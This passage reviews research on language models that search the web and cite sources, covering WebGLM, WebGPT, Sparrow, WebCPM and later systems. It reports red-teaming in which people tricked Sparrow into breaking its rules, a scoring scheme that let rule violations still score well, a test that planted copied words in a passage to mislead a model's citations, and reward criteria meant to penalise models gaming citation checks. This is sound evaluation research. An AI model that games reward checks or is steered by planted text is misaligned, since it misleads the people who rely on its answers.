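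The preference for Sparrow is clearer, since its interval lies entirely above 50%, but its training in conversation may have given it an advantage unrelated to its evidence. When Menick and colleagues compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers that contained links, raters preferred GopherCite's 42.9% of the time, and their choices often depended on structure more than content.

### When evidence makes a reply worse

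DeepMind asked participants to trick Sparrow into breaking specific rules, and they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Training reduced violations of most rules, but not of several others, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suspect that search results contributed. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support medical answers, and even stereotyped opinions, since DeepMind hadn't blocked forums. DeepMind also collected less training data for these rules, and many of the raters who judged preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing. The paper doesn't test these possible causes separately.

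The scoring formula may have made the problem worse, because averaging over many rules weakens the effect of breaking one. DeepMind trained Sparrow on 23 rules. Suppose the rule model assigns a reply a 10% chance of following the rule on medical advice and a 100% chance of following each of the other 22. The geometric mean is still about 0.90. That reply would outscore an average reply that follows every rule as long as its predicted chance of being preferred was above about 55%, and a persuasive medical page could easily raise it that high.

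Reinforcement learning also made the model abstain less often in a test of social bias. Some of the test's questions about people from different groups don't give enough information for an answer, so the correct reply is "I don't know". On these questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Glaese and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the model abstaining less often and tending to give the stereotyped answer instead.

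## Whether WebGLM matches WebGPT

WebGLM, Tsinghua University's cheaper alternative to WebGPT, is built around a 10-billion-parameter model. *WebGLM* reports that the system performs comparably to the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT. The evidence for this is fairly good on the text of the answers but weaker on the references.

### How WebGLM works

| Task | WebGPT | WebGLM |
|---|---|---|
| Finding references | GPT-3 browses as human demonstrators did | One Google search, then a small model ranks the paragraphs |
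| Writing the answer | GPT-3, trained on the demonstrators' answers | A 10-billion-parameter model, trained on 45,000 answers by an OpenAI model |
| Choosing the best answer | Reward model trained on paid comparisons | A 6-billion-parameter scorer trained on forum votes |

WebGLM sends the question to Google once, downloads the result pages in parallel and splits them into paragraphs. A small model called Contriever converts the question and each paragraph into lists of numbers, then uses these lists to score how well each paragraph matches the question. The five highest-scoring paragraphs become the references.

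Contriever wasn't accurate enough on its own. When the developers checked its top five paragraphs for each of 200 questions, only 68.6% were relevant. They gave the same paragraphs to text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, and asked it for an answer with citations. Its choices of paragraphs were right 90.2% of the time. The developers therefore trained Contriever to predict those choices, using the number of words each paragraph shared with the answer. This made Contriever's rankings much more like GPT-3's, but the correctness of the final answers rose only slightly, from 2.732 to 2.757 on a scale of 0 to 3.

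Text-davinci-003 also wrote the training answers. The developers gave it ELI5 questions, five paragraphs for each and one worked example, and it produced 83,000 answers with numbered citations. Some numbers pointed to the wrong paragraph or to none, even where the text was sound. To correct them, software split each answer at its citation marks and compared every piece with every reference:

score = (words in the piece that also occur in the reference) / (all words in the piece)

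The software then added a citation to each piece for every reference that scored above a threshold, and a threshold of 0.57 worked best. For example, if six words of a ten-word piece occur in the second reference, that reference scores 0.6 and is cited. The software also discarded answers that shared few words with their references, cited too few of them or had too many wrong citation numbers, which left 45,000 answers. In a trial with a 2-billion-parameter model, training on the filtered answers raised citation accuracy from 2.655 to 2.743 out of 3 but left correctness at 2.738.

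Word overlap doesn't show whether a sentence means the same as its source. In a training example from the paper's appendix, one reference says that state capitals are important because they house the state governments. The answer cites it for the claim that cities become capitals "because they house the governments of their states", which presents a result of becoming a capital as the reason for it. The answer also cites a second reference that doesn't mention governments.

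The developers trained the scorer on 230,000 pairs of forum answers, treating the answer with more votes in each pair as the better one. An early version favored long answers over good ones. To reduce this bias, the developers found the median length of the answers to each question, cut longer answers to that length and discarded any that were less than half as long. If the median is 200 words, a 500-word answer loses its last 300 words and an 80-word answer is discarded. The remaining answers can still differ in length by a factor of two, and some of the votes were for arguments whose endings had been cut from the training data.

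On pairs of ELI5 answers, the scorer picked the one with more votes 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, using it to select answers raised WebGLM's correctness from 2.757 to 2.810. Unlike the reward models of WebGPT and GopherCite, the scorer doesn't take the references as input. With the scorer, the share of answers that drew only on the references fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.3%.

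### How much time it saves

OpenAI never released WebGPT, so Tsinghua estimated its speed from the 272 questions on OpenAI's demo site. The model wrote about 580 tokens of commands per question, ran 3.82 searches and opened 6.96 pages:

580 tokens ÷ 20 tokens per second + 3.82 × 1.81 seconds + 6.96 × 2.38 seconds ≈ 29 + 6.9 + 16.6 ≈ 52.5 seconds

The speed of 20 tokens per second is GPT-3's, and the times per search and per page are WebGLM's. WebGLM takes an average of 5.4 seconds, measured directly, to find its references.

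WebGLM is plausibly about ten times faster, but this estimate leaves out the time to write the answer. It also counts only one round of browsing, whereas WebGPT's best results needed 64. Those rounds can run at the same time, so they increase the total computation more than the wait.

However, WebGPT could have been faster without giving up browsing. It used about 435 of its 580 tokens, and about 22 seconds, to copy quotes word for word. *WebCPM* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese-language system, also from Tsinghua, that avoids most of this copying. The model writes only the first and last few tokens of a quote, and software finds the passage between them.

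### Scores for answers and references

Fifteen annotators with master's-level education rated answers to the 272 demo questions. The first three rows use a scale of 0 to 3, and the last two a scale of 0 to 1. Perplexity is a commercial search service.

| | WebGLM | WebGPT, 175 billion | WebGPT, 13 billion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of references | 1.980 | 2.512 | 1.782 | 1.652 |
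| Correctness | 2.810 | 2.889 | 2.102 | 2.321 |
| Citation accuracy | 2.757 | 2.837 | 2.769 | 2.512 |
| Answer uses only the references | 0.943 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.726 |
| Truthfulness | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.872 | 0.975 |

WebGLM came close to the larger WebGPT on correctness and citation accuracy, but its references were clearly less relevant. A relevance score of 2 means a reference contains most of the answer, and 3 means it contains all of it.

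Annotators judged the truthfulness of WebGLM's answers from their own knowledge and left the score blank when they couldn't tell. The 99.8% score therefore isn't the share of all its answers that were true, and it probably leaves out errors that only an expert would notice.

Most of the gap in correctness comes from retrieval. Without the scorer, WebGLM scored 2.757 for correctness, compared with WebGPT's 2.889. When the developers gave the same model the passages that WebGPT had collected, it scored 2.884. GPT-3 scored 2.883 with those passages. By this measure, a 10-billion-parameter model can write as good an answer as a much larger one if it has the same evidence.

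Like WebGPT, WebCPM used human browsing demonstrations, which WebGLM did without. Twenty-three annotators recorded 5,500 browsing sessions, averaging 23 actions per session, and models with up to 10 billion parameters learned to imitate them. Raters then compared the system's answers with human ones.

| Source of WebCPM's evidence | At least as good as the human answer |
|---|---|
| One search with the original question | 25.5% |
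| The model's own browsing | 32.5% |
| Facts collected by people | 45.5% |

Browsing did better than a single search, but the single search ranked paragraphs by simple word matching. WebGLM's trained retriever might have narrowed the gap. People still found much better evidence than the model did.

### What "comparable" means

Tsinghua's second test used 200 of the same questions. Evaluators ranked five answers to each, one from a person and one from each of the four systems. WebGLM's answer beat the human one 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger WebGPT, 21% for Perplexity and 18% for the smaller WebGPT.

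A two-point gap on 200 questions is well within sampling error. If we treat the two win rates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 points in WebGPT's favor to about 8 in WebGLM's. WebGLM's 25-point lead over the smaller WebGPT is too large to be due to chance.

A test without human raters also suggests that the two systems are close. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, WebGLM's answers led to the correct short answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 69.5% for WebGPT. But that version of WebGPT didn't use best-of-64 selection.

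The developers removed citation marks before the ranking so that evaluators couldn't favor an answer for its citations. This makes the comparison of the text fairer, but it leaves the references, where WebGLM was weaker, out of the ranking.

The comparison also used only WebGPT answers that OpenAI had already published. WebGLM searched the web more than a year later, possibly with fewer restrictions. Tsinghua describes no filter like OpenAI's block on Reddit and on pages that repeated the question, so WebGLM could have found the original Reddit discussions. One of its answers, about why a video seems shorter the second time, says that a third viewing "may be ruined". That sounds like a forum comment, though a single answer is weak evidence that WebGLM used those discussions.

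WebGLM also depends on a stronger model. Tsinghua didn't have to pay experts to write answers because OpenAI had already trained a model that could write them. The results show that a small model can learn from such answers, but a team without access to a stronger model would still have to get them from people.

### How the systems fared against human answers

Tsinghua doesn't say who wrote the human answers in its ranking test. The appendix includes two, both short and in awkward English. According to one, people who watch something again "feel the time has become faster". OpenAI's evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to those of its trained demonstrators 56% of the time, but Tsinghua's evaluators preferred WebGPT's answers to the human ones only 45% of the time. Either most of the human answers in Tsinghua's test were better than the two samples, or its evaluators judged answers by different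 standards from OpenAI's.

The table shows how often raters preferred each system's answers to human ones. OpenAI and DeepMind counted ties as half.

| System | Human answers | References during rating | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Trained demonstrators, ELI5 | Shown for both | 56% |
| WebGPT | Highest-voted Reddit answers, ELI5 | Removed from WebGPT's answers | 69% |
| GopherCite | Annotators' answers from Wikipedia, Natural Questions | Shown for both | 49.5% |
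| GopherCite | Top Reddit answers that contained links, ELI5 | Worked into the text | 42.9% |
| WebGLM | Unnamed writers, WebGPT's demo questions | Removed | 43% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems. Menick and colleagues warn that GopherCite's figures aren't comparable with WebGPT's, because the questions, raters and rating procedures differed. GopherCite was compared only with Reddit answers that contain links, which they note are better than average, while Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT with top Reddit answers in general. GopherCite's rates also have margins of error of nearly 8 points at 90% confidence, so its 49.5% is consistent with a modest lead or a modest deficit.

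WebCPM's results show how much a comparison with human answers depends on which answers are used. In 32.5% of cases, the system's answers matched or beat those that Qin and colleagues had commissioned and checked. Raters preferred its answers to long answers from DuReader, an older Chinese dataset, in 47.5% of cases.

### Whether people prefer better citations

When references are visible, people may reward an answer for having citations even if the citations don't support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two AI systems with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it.

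Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. The statistical model uses the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model, so a lead of one standardized unit in either kind raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations. Longer answers also tended to win, and they may have had room for more citations. In the controlled experiment by Ding and colleagues, random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, so readers aren't completely indifferent to relevance. The two findings are compatible if people notice a citation on an unrelated subject but miss one that is on topic and doesn't quite support the claim. Many of the irrelevant citations in Search Arena were on topic in this way.

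### Newer small models that search and cite

Developers of recent open models again let the model search repeatedly, but they train it with automatic rewards instead of human comparisons. The simplest reward is for a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that this reward doesn't make citations more faithful. They tested models by copying four words of a model's answer into a retrieved passage it hadn't cited. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. WebGLM might have the same weakness, since its training citations depended on word overlap, but Khan and Bhuyan didn't test it.

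Developers can also reward the citations themselves. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained models on questions that require several linked facts. A judge model checked whether the final response identified the people or things involved, whether the cited pages supported each fact and whether the facts connected to the answer. The reward was:

reward = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × c × s

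Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the share of facts that passed, divided by the share in the best attempt at the same question. A correct answer with half as much support as the best attempt scores 0.85, while a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of its citations. The judge considered at most 20 cited pages, so that a model couldn't raise its score by citing everything it found.

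This reward also improved accuracy. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for the same model trained only on correct answers.

*ATTRICITE* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a narrower task. A 4-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a scientific paper and searches for the work the passage cites. It must choose a paper it has retrieved, so it can't invent a reference.

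In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long reports that cite specific passages. They trained it first on 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering, then with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. A judge model scored each report against a list of criteria, which another model updated during training. The new criteria could penalize tricks such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look precise.

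The model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, while OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial service, averaged 64.9. The model cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for Deep Research. But on 47 questions about rare genetic diseases, systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts that experts expected.

An extra reward for citation quality made little difference to DR Tulu's overall results. Like WebGLM, DR Tulu was first trained on output from a stronger model, but its second stage, reinforcement learning, depended less on stronger models. Its average score rose by 5.7 points after 1,000 steps in which OpenAI models generated the criteria and scored the reports. The gain was 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model Shao and colleagues had started from, was used for both tasks instead.
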